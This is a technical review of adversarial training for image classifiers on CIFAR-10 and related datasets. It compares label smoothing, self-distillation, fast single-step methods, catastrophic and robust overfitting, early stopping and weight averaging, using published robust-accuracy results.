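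Gowal and colleagues found no benefit from smoothing in a different setting, where they added unlabelled images to CIFAR-10 and used another classifier to guess their labels. Smoothing the guessed labels lowered robust accuracy, with no clear relation to the amount of smoothing, even though it should have reduced the harm from wrong guesses. They kept the original CIFAR-10 labels hard, so the result doesn't contradict Pang and colleagues', but it does count against assuming that smoothing helps wherever labels are unreliable.

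### Soft labels from a trained network

Uniform smoothing gives every wrong class the same target probability, so for a picture of a cat, "dog" gets the same probability as "truck". Distillation instead trains a student network on the predictions of a trained teacher network. These predictions serve as soft labels, which can differ from image to image. In self-distillation, the teacher and student have the same architecture.

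In *Robust Overfitting may be mitigated by properly learned smoothening*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) combined soft labels from self-distillation with weight averaging to reduce robust overfitting. They reported that robust accuracy rose by 0.22 to 2.03 points, but this gain can't be credited to the soft labels alone. To rule out gradient masking, they also tested their networks on adversarial examples made on other networks. The strength of this check depends on which other networks were used.

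Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, proposed a reason why soft labels should help. Adversarial training gives a perturbed image the label of the original, but the perturbation can make the image more ambiguous. If the correct label distribution for a group of perturbed images were 90% "cat" and 10% other classes, labeling them all 100% "cat" would act like mislabeling 10% of them. A large network can eventually memorize such errors, which lowers its accuracy on new images. To support this, they ran ordinary training on a fixed set of adversarially perturbed images and saw clear overfitting at large perturbation limits. They saw no such overfitting on images with random noise, even when the noise was very strong.

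Their method first trains a teacher adversarially, then trains a student on the targets

$$\lambda\,f_T(x')+(1-\lambda)\,y$$

where $f_T(x')$ is the teacher's prediction for the adversarial example, $y$ is the original hard label, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. The temperature $T$ divides the teacher's scores before they become probabilities, so a higher $T$ gives softer predictions. Chen and colleagues had used $T=2$ and $\lambda=0.5$. Dong and colleagues chose both values by checking how well the resulting probabilities predicted the labels of adversarial validation images, which gave 1.47 and 0.8 on CIFAR-10. Their AutoAttack results for a ResNet-18 were:

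| Training | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD training | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| Self-distillation, Chen and colleagues' values | 48.76% | 46.33% |
| Self-distillation, chosen values | 49.05% | 48.80% |

The gain over plain training is 7.38 points at the last checkpoint but only 1.70 at the best checkpoint. Most of the larger gain comes from protection against robust overfitting, which early stopping also provides. The remaining 1.70 points were measured with AutoAttack, so they are unlikely to come from the kind of gradient masking that inflated accuracy under PGD-20. But they don't show that a teacher is better than uniform smoothing, because Dong and colleagues' main comparison doesn't include a uniformly smoothed network. Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18 with smoothing of 0.3 reached 49.24%, slightly above the best distilled network, without training a teacher.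 The two studies used different recipes and slightly different versions of ResNet-18, so only a direct comparison could show which kind of label works better.

Later work removed the separate teacher. Wu, Wang and Chen (2024), in *Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training*, observed that robust networks tend to give smoother and better-calibrated predictions, with confidence that more closely matches their accuracy. Their method mixes the hard labels with predictions from a running average of the network's own weights. This saves a second training run but introduces weight averaging, so a fair baseline would be plain PGD training with weight averaging and a tuned amount of uniform smoothing, both of which add very little computation.

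## Cheaper attacks during training and what the extra steps buy (2019 onward)

The attack uses most of the computation in adversarial training, and weight averaging and label smoothing add little by comparison. With K PGD steps, each update takes K+1 forward and backward passes instead of one. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) reported that a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 took 780 minutes to train ordinarily and 5,418 minutes, nearly four days, with plain seven-step PGD training. For adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, one earlier group had used 53 graphics processors and another had used 128.

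Since 2019, researchers have made adversarial training much faster, but a large part of the speedup came from changes to the training recipe that also help PGD training.

### Using each backward pass twice

The backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also provide the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Free adversarial training, which Shafahi and colleagues proposed, uses both gradients to update the weights and the perturbation together after each pass. This gives only one attack step per weight update, so the method trains on the same batch m times in a row, and each step builds on the previous perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues divided the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of updates the same. The last perturbation for one batch becomes the starting point for the next, even though the images are different.

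| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-20 | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free, m = 2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free, m = 4 | 87.83% | 41.15% | 800 |
| Free, m = 8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Free, m = 10 | 83.94% | 46.31% | 785 |
| PGD-7 | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

With m = 8, Free training was slightly more robust than PGD-7 training and took about a seventh of the time. But the PGD-7 network was the one Mądry released, trained with 2017 settings, and plain PGD training with better recipes later beat that network by several points.

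Shafahi and colleagues were more careful in comparing their method, Free training, with YOPO, which also saves gradient computation. YOPO's best reported accuracy under PGD-20 was 47.98%, using WRN-34-10 and batches of 256 images. Free training with m = 10 had reached 46.31%, more than a point below YOPO, but it reached 48.03% when they used the same network and batch size as YOPO.

### A single step from a random start

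Training with FGSM needs only two passes per update, but PGD could easily fool the networks that earlier attempts had produced. Free training works even though it also takes steps of the full size $\epsilon$. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference, because Free training starts from an earlier perturbation and FGSM starts from the clean image. When they started FGSM from a random perturbation within the limit, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 0% to 44.01%. Increasing the step from 8/255 to 10/255 raised it to 46.06%.

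They also borrowed two techniques from DAWNBench, a competition for training networks quickly. A cyclic schedule raises the learning rate in a straight line from zero to a maximum and lowers it again, which reduces the number of epochs needed. Mixed precision does much of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers, which newer graphics processors handle faster. Wong and colleagues applied both techniques to all three training methods and measured how long each took to reach 45% robust accuracy. They also timed the original code for the two older methods:

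| Training | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD-7, original code | 205 | 1,456 | 4,966 |
| Free, original code | 205 | 198 | 674 |
| PGD-7, new recipe | 10 | 105 | 17.5 |
| Free, new recipe | 80 | 13.1 | 17.4 |
| Single step, new recipe | 15 | 25.4 | 6.3 |

With the new recipe, the time per epoch is nearly proportional to the number of passes per update. Free training needs one pass, single-step training two and PGD-7 eight, and their times per epoch have a ratio of 1 to 1.9 to 8.0.

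Single-step training took about six minutes, compared with 83 hours for Mądry's code, so it was about 780 times faster. But PGD-7 with the new recipe was already 284 times faster than Mądry's code, and replacing its seven steps with one gave only a further factor of 2.8. (The factor of 284 includes a change from a wide ResNet to a ResNet-18, so it doesn't all come from the schedule and the arithmetic.)

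Stopping at 45% also leaves out the benefit of the extra steps. In longer runs with the new recipe, PGD-7 reached 50.69% in 69 minutes, single-step training 46.06% in 12 minutes and Free training 46.18% in 21 minutes. Wong and colleagues' conclusion that single-step training can be just as effective as PGD training is true relative to the 45.80% reported in Mądry's paper, but single-step training was 4.6 points worse than PGD training with their own recipe.

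On ImageNet, single-step training took 12 hours and Free training took 52, and their robust accuracy was almost equal at a perturbation limit of 2/255. Free training did worse when Wong and colleagues used the new ImageNet recipe, but they cautioned that they had not tuned the recipe for Free training.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Single-step training can fail completely after a small change in settings. When Wong and colleagues used a step size of 16/255 instead of 10/255, robust accuracy was 0%. In this failure, which they named catastrophic overfitting, accuracy under PGD collapses within an epoch or two, while accuracy under FGSM, the training attack, rises sharply.

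FGSM is certain to find the worst perturbation only if the loss is linear across the allowed set. Otherwise, training can lower the loss at the point where the single step lands and leave it high elsewhere. Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 1 at the clean image, rises to 3 at an offset of 3 levels, and falls to 0.2 at 8 levels. FGSM jumps straight to 8 levels and misses the peak, while PGD, with steps of 2 levels, stays near the peak and finds the high loss.

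*SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) reports this pattern in a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255. The network's accuracy was high against FGSM with a step of 6/255 but dropped sharply with a step of only 2/255.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, measured how linear the loss is by comparing its gradient at an image with its gradient at a random point nearby:

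$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y),\;\nabla_x L(\theta,x+\eta,y)\big)\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise within the limit. This gradient alignment is 1 if the loss is linear and about 0 if the two gradients are unrelated. In a ResNet-18 trained with FGSM, the alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, around epoch 23. At the same time, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0% and accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%.

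The collapse can occur even in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced it in a network with one convolutional layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

#### Why a random start helps

PGD training does not need perturbations from the whole allowed set. When Andriushchenko and Flammarion moved every training perturbation to a corner of the set, robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for normal PGD training. They were testing an explanation from Wong and colleagues, who thought that a random start helps because the network sees perturbations from the whole set, not just its corners.

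They proposed that a random start helps by making the perturbation smaller, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. With a random start, a step of size $\alpha$ and clipping at $\epsilon$, the root-mean-square change to a pixel value is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}}$$

For $\epsilon=8$ and $\alpha=10$ levels, FGSM with a random start produces a root-mean-square perturbation of 7.1 levels, compared with 8 for ordinary FGSM. Training with FGSM from the clean image, with a step of 7 levels and early stopping, gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%. This was almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start and well above the 36.35% with a step of 8.

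Size can't be the whole explanation, however, because de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022) prevented the collapse with much larger perturbations in *Make Some Noise*. Their method, N-FGSM, adds uniform noise of up to $2\epsilon$, then takes a step of $\epsilon$ and does not clip the result to the limit. If the noise and the step are unrelated, the root-mean-square change is about 12 levels. In their plots, the loss surface stayed smooth after N-FGSM training, so the strong noise may make the network less likely to bend the loss around each image.

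A random start also works only up to a perturbation limit that varies between studies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that it worked on CIFAR-10 up to 9/255 and failed at 10/255, while de Jorge and colleagues found that it already failed at 8/255. Both studies used a ResNet-18 variant, 30 epochs and a cyclic schedule, so smaller differences in settings, or chance, must determine whether training collapses near that point.

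### GradAlign compared with a second attack step

Andriushchenko and Flammarion developed GradAlign, which adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. Minimizing this penalty requires differentiating a gradient, so training takes about three times as long as with FGSM alone. They compared GradAlign with other methods by training a ResNet-18 five times with each. The table gives accuracy on 1,000 test images under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. The cost column multiplies the number of epochs by the passes per update. For GradAlign it uses the measured slowdown.

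| Training | Cost in passes over the data | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 60 | 0.02% | 0.00% |
| FGSM, random start | 60 | 45.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD-2 | 90 | 48.43% | 9.92% |
| Free, m = 8 | 96 | 45.90% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with GradAlign | about 180 | 47.58% | 28.88% |
| PGD-10 | 330 | 50.04% | 33.24% |

At the usual limit of 8/255, most of the benefit of a multi-step attack comes from the second step. PGD-2 was 3.3 points better than a single step from a random start and took 50% more computation. Ten steps added another 1.6 points but took 3.7 times as much computation as two. PGD-2 also did slightly better than GradAlign with about half the computation.

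GradAlign is more useful at 16/255, where single-step training collapsed and PGD-2 had a standard deviation of 14 points between runs. PGD-10 was still 4.4 points ahead of GradAlign. The strength of the GradAlign penalty was tuned on the test sets, which may have improved its results slightly.

PGD-2 did this well only after careful tuning. With a random start and steps of 4/255, it reached 45.06%. Doubling the step size raised this to 48.07%, and starting from the clean image with steps of 4/255 gave the 48.43% in the table. So the choice of step size and starting point mattered about as much as the second attack step. Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out that the paper that introduced YOPO had reported only 32.51% for a baseline with three PGD steps, even against a weaker attack. They suspect the baseline's step size was the cause.

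de Jorge and colleagues reported that N-FGSM matched or beat GradAlign in a third of the time. Pan and Yao's benchmark supports this. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM scored 47.77% under AutoAttack and GradAlign 47.99%, a difference smaller than either method's standard deviation, and GradAlign took 2.9 times as long to train.

### The FastAT Benchmark

Pan and Yao published their benchmark in April 2026. It covers 19 fast methods, almost all with a single attack step, and two versions of plain PGD training. All use a weight decay of 5e-4, batches of 128 images and 100 epochs with a learning rate that rises and then falls. Pan and Yao set aside 1,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and chose the checkpoint with the best PGD-10 accuracy on them. Besides CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200. These are the AutoAttack results for some of the methods, with standard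 deviations over three runs:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, with weight averaging | 50.49 ± 0.15% | 26.90 ± 0.17% | 19.77 ± 0.16% | 7,027 |
| PGD, without weight averaging | 44.33 ± 0.08% | 21.44 ± 0.23% | 17.04 ± 0.08% | 6,954 |
| NuAT | 50.10 ± 0.18% | 14.41 ± 3.29% | 10.20 ± 0.44% | 2,937 |
| LIET | 49.99 ± 0.15% | 26.64 ± 0.13% | 19.88 ± 0.09% | 2,605 |
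| FGSM-PGI | 49.89 ± 0.08% | 26.29 ± 0.16% | 19.55 ± 0.11% | 2,647 |
| N-FGSM | 47.77 ± 0.41% | 24.86 ± 0.46% | 18.79 ± 0.08% | 1,941 |
| Free | 44.34 ± 0.17% | 21.76 ± 0.25% | 13.51 ± 0.12% | 1,979 |
| FGSM, random start | 43.09 ± 5.33% | 21.42 ± 2.24% | 16.33 ± 0.67% | 1,902 |
| FGSM | 37.28 ± 0.30% | 16.62 ± 0.54% | 14.87 ± 3.77% | 1,996 |

NuAT penalizes differences between a network's outputs on clean and perturbed images. FGSM-PGI starts its single step from perturbations computed earlier in training, and LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse.

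Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed single-step methods can match or beat PGD training with much less computation. That conclusion depends heavily on which version of PGD training is used for comparison. On CIFAR-10, 15 of the 19 fast methods score higher than PGD without weight averaging, though Free training does so by only 0.01 points, and none scores higher than PGD with averaging. The closest methods come within about half a point of it and train in roughly 40% of the time. On Tiny-ImageNet, LIET is 0.11 points ahead of PGD with averaging, which is less than the standard deviation of the PGD runs.

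The version without averaging is also a surprisingly weak baseline. It scored 4.2 points below Pang and colleagues' ResNet-18, which reached 48.51% with neither averaging nor label smoothing. Pan and Yao don't make clear whether their version kept label smoothing. But missing smoothing would probably explain little of the 4.2-point difference, because smoothing of 0.4, the value in their recipe, added only 0.32 points to Pang's ResNet-18. The schedule or some other training difference probably matters more, so the gap between the two PGD versions doesn't cleanly measure the benefit of averaging.

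PGD training with averaging also has better clean accuracy than the most robust single-step methods. On CIFAR-10 it reaches 82.36%, compared with 80.98% for NuAT and 80.68% for LIET. On CIFAR-100, LIET's robust accuracy is only 0.26 points lower than that of PGD training with averaging, but its clean accuracy is 7.15 points lower.

The ranking also depends on the attack used for evaluation. On CIFAR-10, seven single-step methods beat PGD training with averaging under PGD-50, led by LIET with 55.97% against 54.17%, but none of them beats it under AutoAttack. SSAT, another single-step method, drops from 51.46% under PGD-50 to 38.33% under AutoAttack.

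The results of a few methods varied widely between runs. On CIFAR-10, the AutoAttack accuracy of ELLE, which encourages a locally linear loss, had a standard deviation of 25.27 points. An average over three runs is not very informative for a method that works in some of them and collapses in others. Ordinary FGSM varied far less. It normally collapses to 0%, but here it averaged 37.28% because weight averaging and the checkpoint rule preserved some of the robustness it had before the collapse.

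### How much tuning the fast methods need

NuAT had the best result of any single-step method on CIFAR-10 but the worst in the benchmark's results for CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. This seems to conflict with Pan and Yao's statement that the rankings are broadly the same across datasets. NuAT may suit only easy datasets, or its settings may need to change with the dataset.

Teymourian and colleagues argue that several fast methods avoid catastrophic overfitting only after extensive tuning for each dataset and network. The time for a single run does not include this tuning. A method that trains in a third of the time loses its speed advantage if it needs three runs to find good settings.

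Their own method, SORA, adjusts its step size during training. For each pixel value it draws a random step between 0 and a maximum

$$\alpha^*=\min\Big(\alpha_{\max},\ \frac{\alpha_0}{1-v}\Big)$$

where $\alpha_0$ is a fixed base value and $v$ is a running measure of how well the gradient at the perturbed image agrees with the gradient at the starting point. If the loss is nearly linear, $v$ is close to 1 and SORA allows large steps. As the loss starts to bend, $v$ falls and the steps shrink. With $v=0.9$ the maximum is ten times $\alpha_0$, unless the cap is lower, and with $v=0.5$ it is twice $\alpha_0$. Training already computes nearly everything needed for this. In one FGSM run, a closely related measure began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM and PGD visibly separated.

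Teymourian and colleagues used the same SORA settings for every dataset and network, and ran each competing method with the single best configuration reported in earlier work. This is a reasonable test of how a method performs without new tuning, but it doesn't show how the methods would compare if each were tuned for the dataset. It also puts a competing method at a disadvantage if its published settings come from a different kind of network.

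### A method that survived half its runs

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, November 2026) is mainly about why training doesn't correct the collapse. Pan, who co-wrote the benchmark, trained a ResNet-18 with FGSM and saved the current weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these checkpoints, the current weights' accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while their clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The averaged weights stayed at 44% to 46% under PGD-10 throughout.

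Pan then measured the training loss and the robustness along the straight line from the averaged weights to the current ones. After the collapse, robustness fell by 69% to 77% along this line, but the training loss never varied by more than 7.5%. Since the loss hardly changes, its gradient barely pushes training back toward the robust weights.

This suggested replacing the weights with their running average whenever PGD-10 accuracy on the validation images falls more than 8 points below its best value. Pan applied this to a new single-step method that combines a NuAT-style penalty with a second penalty on the difference between clean and perturbed outputs. Without these resets, two of four CIFAR-10 runs averaged 50.67% under AutoAttack, while the other two collapsed to 7.57% and 7.48%. With resets available, none of the four runs collapsed, and they averaged 50.45%, almost the same as PGD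 training with weight averaging in the benchmark. A run took a little over an hour, compared with about two for PGD training.

The resets probably helped less than these averages suggest. Only one of the four protected runs had a reset. Another used the same random seed as an unprotected run that had collapsed, yet it survived without a reset. Pan notes that adding measurements during training can change the random numbers and therefore which runs collapse. Pan also calculates that four runs without a collapse are compatible with a true collapse rate as high as 53%.

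Two runs that were identical up to epoch 18 provide more direct evidence. With the threshold at 8 points, a reset rescued the run, which finished at 50.61%. With the threshold at 10, the reset came an epoch later, when the running average had already deteriorated, and the run finished at 7.94%. So resetting can work, but it adds another sensitive setting. It also failed with ordinary FGSM training, because the running average eventually lost its robustness too.

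NuAT may have done badly on the harder datasets in the benchmark largely because its penalty was too strong for them. In Pan's experiments, the new method scored only 11.20% on CIFAR-100 and 7.80% on Tiny-ImageNet when the NuAT-style penalty was set to 4.0, the weight used on CIFAR-10. Reducing the weight to 1.0 raised these scores to 26.10% and 20.47%.

The new method's lead on CIFAR-100 also came from tuning. Before tuning, it scored 26.10%, behind LIET's 26.64%. After Pan adjusted the weights of both penalties, it reached 27.15%, ahead of LIET and of PGD training with averaging, which scored 26.90%. Pan took the rival methods' scores from the benchmark, where LIET and PGD training had used the common recipe without a comparable search for better settings on CIFAR-100.

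## Early stopping and weight averaging bring plain PGD training level with newer methods (2020 onward)

Multi-step PGD training normally avoids the sudden collapse seen in single-step training, but it still gradually loses robustness late in training. Rice and colleagues named this decline robust overfitting and avoided it by keeping the weights from when robustness peaked.

### The decline after the first learning-rate cut

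Rice and colleagues trained a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Its robust accuracy on test images under PGD-10 fell from 56.8% shortly after the first learning-rate cut to 48.6% at the end of training, even though robust accuracy on the training images kept improving. Clean accuracy rose slightly, from 86.1% to 86.6%, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the drop.

Robust overfitting differs from catastrophic overfitting, which a stronger attack on the training images can reveal. Robust overfitting appears only on images outside the training set, even when training and testing use the same attack. It can occur without the sudden collapse seen in catastrophic overfitting. When Rice and colleagues reduced the step size of single-step training enough to prevent that collapse, robust accuracy still fell by 6.1 points from its peak.

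They found the same decline on three other datasets, including SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They also tested an $\ell_2$ limit, which restricts the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes instead of the largest single change. The table gives robust accuracy, converted from their error rates. The end-of-training results are averages over the last five epochs.

| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best checkpoint | End of training | Drop in points |
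|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% | 6.6 |
| SVHN | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 74.8% | 73.6% | 1.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 71.6% | 68.9% | 2.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% | 6.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 | 43.2% | 37.5% | 5.7 |
| ImageNet | $\ell_\infty$, 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% | 22.8 |
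| ImageNet | $\ell_2$, value unclear | 37.0% | 5.2% | 31.8 |

The ImageNet drops are the largest but also the least certain. Rice and colleagues started from released networks and continued training them, and the results varied a lot between epochs, with a standard deviation of 8.87 points over the last five epochs under the $\ell_\infty$ attack. The paper also gives three different values for the $\ell_2$ limit on ImageNet: 76/255, 128/255 and 3.

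Neither smoother learning-rate schedules nor larger networks prevented the decline. Doubling the width of the CIFAR-10 network raised its best robust accuracy to 58.2% and its final robust accuracy to 51.2%, still a drop of 7 points. Larger networks and longer training both let the model fit the training data more closely, but only longer training made it less robust.

### Equal stopping changes the comparison with TRADES

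At its best checkpoint, plain PGD training had 42.3% robust error under the attack from the TRADES code, slightly lower than the 43.4% published for TRADES. TRADES also needed early stopping to do this well. When Rice and colleagues ran its code for the full 200 epochs, its robust error rose to 50.6%.

With their own, slightly stronger attack, the robust accuracies were:

| Training | Best checkpoint | End of training |
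|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| TRADES | 55.0% | 49.4% |

Plain PGD training beats TRADES by 1.8 points when both use their best checkpoints, and TRADES leads by 0.8 points at the end of training. If the best TRADES checkpoint is compared with the final weights of plain training, TRADES leads by 6.4 points. Earlier comparisons between TRADES and Mądry's fully trained network were mismatched in much the same way.

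Stopping both methods early removes that large lead, but the comparison still doesn't show which loss is better, because the two codebases used different weight decay. Gowal and colleagues later found TRADES about a point ahead of PGD training when both stopped early.

### Choosing a checkpoint without the test set

Picking the checkpoint with the highest test accuracy uses the test set for tuning, which can inflate the result. To measure this effect, Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a ResNet-18 checkpoint. That checkpoint had 46.9% robust error on the test set, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set, a difference of about 20 of the 10,000 test images.

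With a validation set of only 1,000 images and robust accuracy near 53%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. Early stopping still works because every checkpoint is tested on the same images, which cancels much of the error, and because the drop in accuracy after the peak is several times larger than that error. Choosing a checkpoint on the test set probably inflates results more when accuracy jumps from epoch to epoch, as it did on ImageNet, because more checkpoints score well by chance.

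Training length still matters when the best checkpoint is saved. Gowal and colleagues, who chose checkpoints using validation images, got 49.89% robust accuracy with 100 epochs, 50.80% with 200 and 50.16% with 400. Changing the number of epochs also changes how long the network trains before each learning-rate cut.

### Remedies that failed to beat stopping

Rice and colleagues also tried standard remedies for overfitting. An $\ell_1$ penalty adds the absolute values of the weights to the loss, and an $\ell_2$ penalty, the usual form of weight decay, adds their squares. Cutout hides a random patch of each training image. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. These are the results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the best strength they found for each:

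| Remedy | Best checkpoint | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| $\ell_1$ penalty | 51.4% | 47.0% |
| $\ell_2$ penalty | 53.6% | 44.8% or 48.6% |
| Cutout | 53.3% | 51.2% |
| Mixup | 53.7% | 50.9% |

Early stopping with the validation set gave 53.1%, which none of the four matched when training ran to the end. Combining them with early stopping gained at most 0.4 points over the best checkpoint without them, too small a difference to show an improvement from single runs. Weak settings did not stop the overfitting, and strong ones kept the network from learning enough. Only adding a large set of unlabelled images clearly improved on early stopping.

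The paper reports two robust error rates for the $\ell_2$ penalty at the end of training, 55.2% in the main text and 51.4% in an appendix table. The same table lists an increase of 8.8 points from the best checkpoint's 46.4%, which matches only 55.2%. But the text also calls $\ell_2$ the best explicit penalty, which is consistent only with 51.4%, because the $\ell_1$ penalty reached 53.0%. The paper also gives two values for the best penalty strength, 5e-3 in a figure caption and 5e-2 in the text. The conclusion about early stopping holds with either error rate.

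### Why robust accuracy falls

By the end of adversarial training, a network does far better on its training images than on new ones. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) reports that a ResNet-18 had 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images after 200 epochs. With ordinary training, the gap between training and test accuracy on clean images is always below 10 points.

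The network also becomes confident in its wrong predictions. *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2021) found that the average loss on attacked test images rose to about 4. A network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3.

#### Sharp minima

One explanation concerns how quickly the loss rises when the weights change slightly. The training loss and the test loss have somewhat different minima. If the loss is nearly flat around the final weights, this mismatch costs little, but in a sharp minimum it can cost a lot. Stutz and colleagues measured flatness as the average increase in loss under random weight changes $\nu$:

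$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta+\nu,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]-\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

Each layer's change could be up to half the size of that layer's weights. Each changed network was attacked anew, because reusing old adversarial examples would underestimate the loss. The minimum became sharper as soon as robust overfitting began. Across all the models, sharpness measured with random weight changes had a correlation of 0.85 with the loss on attacked test images, compared with only 0.54 when measured with the most harmful changes.

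The correlation is strong, but it doesn't explain why training moves toward sharp minima. A flat minimum also doesn't guarantee high robustness. In *Adversarial Weight Perturbation*'s comparison of methods, early stopping gave the flattest loss but not the best robust test accuracy, because the network had not yet learned enough from its training images.

#### Too little data and unsuitable labels

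Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, attribute robust overfitting to the difference between a finite training set and the full population of images. They found it even in a form of training that limits the average perturbation across the dataset instead of the perturbation of each image. Accounting for sampling error in the training objective reduced it. But ordinary training also uses finite datasets and overfits much less, so this explanation holds only if robust classification requires more data than standard classification. *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites earlier work showing that it does, even for simple data models.

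In Dong and colleagues' label-noise explanation, the problem is instead that hard labels are too certain for perturbed images. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, also think hard labels do harm, but through the features the network learns. Wheels, for example, help distinguish cars and trucks from animals, but they also raise the score for "truck" on a picture of a car, which a hard label penalizes. Early in training, the network benefits from such shared features. Later, it can reduce the training loss further only by relying on them less, and it becomes less robust on new images.

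To test this, Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributed to a class's score on attacked images, then compared these contributions between classes. Their ResNet-18 reached its best robust accuracy at epoch 108 of 200. The contributions grew more similar between classes until then and were considerably less similar by the end of training. With distillation, both similarity and robustness fell much less. But distillation changes the labels as well as the features, so the comparison can't show that losing shared features causes the decline in robustness.

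#### Images that the network cannot learn robustly

In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, Lee and Chung (2026) offer more direct evidence because they changed the training data. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks, ten with each of six training methods, using different random seeds, and examined each network at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. For the larger WRN-34-10, the number was 1,559.

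They argue that a network first learns the features it can use robustly. The loss on most images then becomes small, but the images it can't learn still produce large gradients, so the network memorizes random details of them, which an attacker can exploit on other images. Lee and Chung prove that this happens in a simplified two-layer network that cannot use one of the features in the data. On a two-class problem, the network's robust test error approaches zero when there are no unlearnable images, but stays near one half or higher when there are even a small number of them.

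They then built CIFAR-10 training sets in which unlearnable images replaced up to 20% of the learnable ones. Robust overfitting in plain PGD training worsened as that share increased. Distillation prevented it when the teacher was uncertain about the unlearnable images, but not when the teacher was confident. In a separate test of five distillation methods, robust accuracy fell from its peak by an average of 0.53 points with an uncertain teacher and 7.23 points with a confident one.

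However, the number of unlearnable images doesn't predict how much robustness a network will lose. Wide networks have far fewer of them than ResNet-18, yet both lost about eight points in the CIFAR-10 experiments described above. Some of these images may also have ambiguous or wrong labels, which would support Dong and colleagues' explanation. Lee and Chung reply that larger networks learn many of them, but some of the rest could still have bad labels.

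Soft labels reduce robust overfitting, but this doesn't help decide between the explanations, because soft labels would correct noisy labels, preserve shared features and reduce the pressure to memorize difficult images.

### Weight averaging

Weight averaging, which Chen and colleagues used together with soft labels, also helps on its own. After each training update, the program changes a second copy of the weights, $\theta'$, according to

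$$\theta'\leftarrow\tau\,\theta'+(1-\tau)\,\theta$$

where $\theta$ is the current set of weights and $\tau$ is slightly below 1. Training continues from $\theta$ as usual, and researchers evaluate $\theta'$. With $\tau=0.999$, weights from 1,000 updates ago count about 37% as much as the newest ones. For batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images, 1,000 updates take about ten epochs.

Gowal and colleagues tested weight averaging on a WRN-28-10. It raised robust accuracy by 1.41 points without extra images and by 0.73 points with 500,000 additional unlabelled ones. Ten unaveraged runs without extra images had a mean of 50.80% and a standard deviation of 0.23 points, so the 1.41-point gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Replacing plain PGD training with TRADES, also without extra images, gained 1.11 points. Averaging therefore brought plain PGD training slightly above unaveraged TRADES, with almost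 no extra computation. TRADES can use averaging too, so a fair comparison would apply it to both methods.

Averaging also makes the choice of checkpoint less critical. Robust accuracy normally peaks only briefly after a cut in the learning rate, so a researcher who tests checkpoints at intervals can miss the peak. Gowal and colleagues found that with averaging, robust accuracy stayed near its maximum for about 25 epochs. The averaged weights also reached about 50% robust accuracy against PGD-40 early in training, when the learning rate was still high. Large updates make the current weights fluctuate, and averaging probably cancels much of this fluctuation, which has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate.

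But averaging only delays robust overfitting. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021) point out in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* that the older, more robust weights gradually count for less in the average. In their runs, the averaged weights also lost robust accuracy after the learning-rate cut, though more slowly than the unaveraged weights.

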